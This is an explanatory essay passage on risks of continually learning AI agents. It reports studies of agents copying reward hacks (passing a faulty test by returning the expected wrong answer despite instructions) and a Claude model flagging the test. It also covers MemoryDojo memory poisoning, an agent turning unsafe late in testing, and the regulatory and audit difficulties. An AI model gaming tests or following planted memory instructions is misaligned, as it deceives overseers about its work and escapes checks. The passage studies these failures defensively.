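Agents that share their work can pass on bad habits as well as useful lessons. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong and correct code would fail it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop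 and explain if the task was impossible.

When they worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. The label clearly matters, since changing it changed how many agents copied the same cheat. But the record also showed agents a working method when no honest solution could pass, which may be why some still copied rejected cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

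Adding a line to the record afterwards, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. An honest teammate's warning that the test was faulty was much less effective once the record marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents cheating after the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A team of learning agents would therefore need to catch a bad lesson before it spreads.

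The study is not direct evidence about lifelong learning, because the weights were fixed and the habit of cheating weakened when a fresh agent took over. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or a training set. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

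### Test results that go out of date

A safety test measures a system as it is at the time of the test. For a frozen model, the result stays valid as long as the surrounding software and instructions don't change much. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told IBM Think that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", because people expect what worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

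Even small risks add up when updates are frequent. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the original test would have caught. A model updated once a month has a 99% chance of avoiding such a fault that month. A model updated every two hours gets 84 updates a week and has only a 43% chance of avoiding one in its first week.

The change may also come without warning. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent that behaved safely in a simulated service job as its memory grew, then suddenly became unsafe at round 60, so a 50-round test would have missed the change.

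In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning would undermine much of current AI regulation. Parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is used as a proxy for capability. If a model can gain abilities through use, the computing power used in its original training becomes a worse guide to whether it needs regulating. An audit before release would also miss a dangerous skill that the model picked up later in a university laboratory.

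Legal responsibility would also be harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains its model not to discriminate by race, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change without intending it and has little ability to detect it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns. Rules that focus on a developer's conduct have the same difficulty if the important changes happen after release.

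Wilf-Townsend is mainly concerned with models whose weights change. But Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe while their weights stayed the same, so testing the weights again would not have detected the decline. An audit of such an agent also has to cover its memory, which may differ between users' copies.

### What safer updates cost in speed

Developers can release lessons in stages instead of applying each one immediately. Libratus added its repairs only in the morning, so a gap could stay open for a whole day, or about 6,000 hands, and longer if the calculation hadn't settled overnight. A team of agents could do something similar by following Vaid's suggestion to mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but teammates would have to wait until then to build on it.

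Rollback allows faster updates because developers can undo a mistake after release, but someone has to notice the mistake and find everything it affected. In the MemoryDojo experiments, agents sometimes followed the planted instruction and then wrote new notes about what they had done. With the tuned text, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned material drew at least partly on notes that agents had written or changed after the original one. Deleting the original note would have left those later notes in place. Restoring the whole memory from an earlier date would remove them, but would also reopen any exploit the system had since learned to stop.

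Regulators could require continuous monitoring, inspect individual users' copies or limit how a model may change. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each user's copy would raise privacy concerns. Limits on learning would keep the original audit valid for longer, but could prevent the system from learning a fix it needs.

Retesting after every update gives the most assurance but takes the most time. A fixed set of old attacks is quick to run, but KataGo's repaired networks beat their old adversaries and still lost to new ones. Training a new adversary against each version would be a better test. Training the adversary that beat KataGo's May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or about three days on a hundred of the same GPUs. At that rate, a developer who tested every version this way could release a repair only every few days, and attackers could keep using a known exploit in the meantime.
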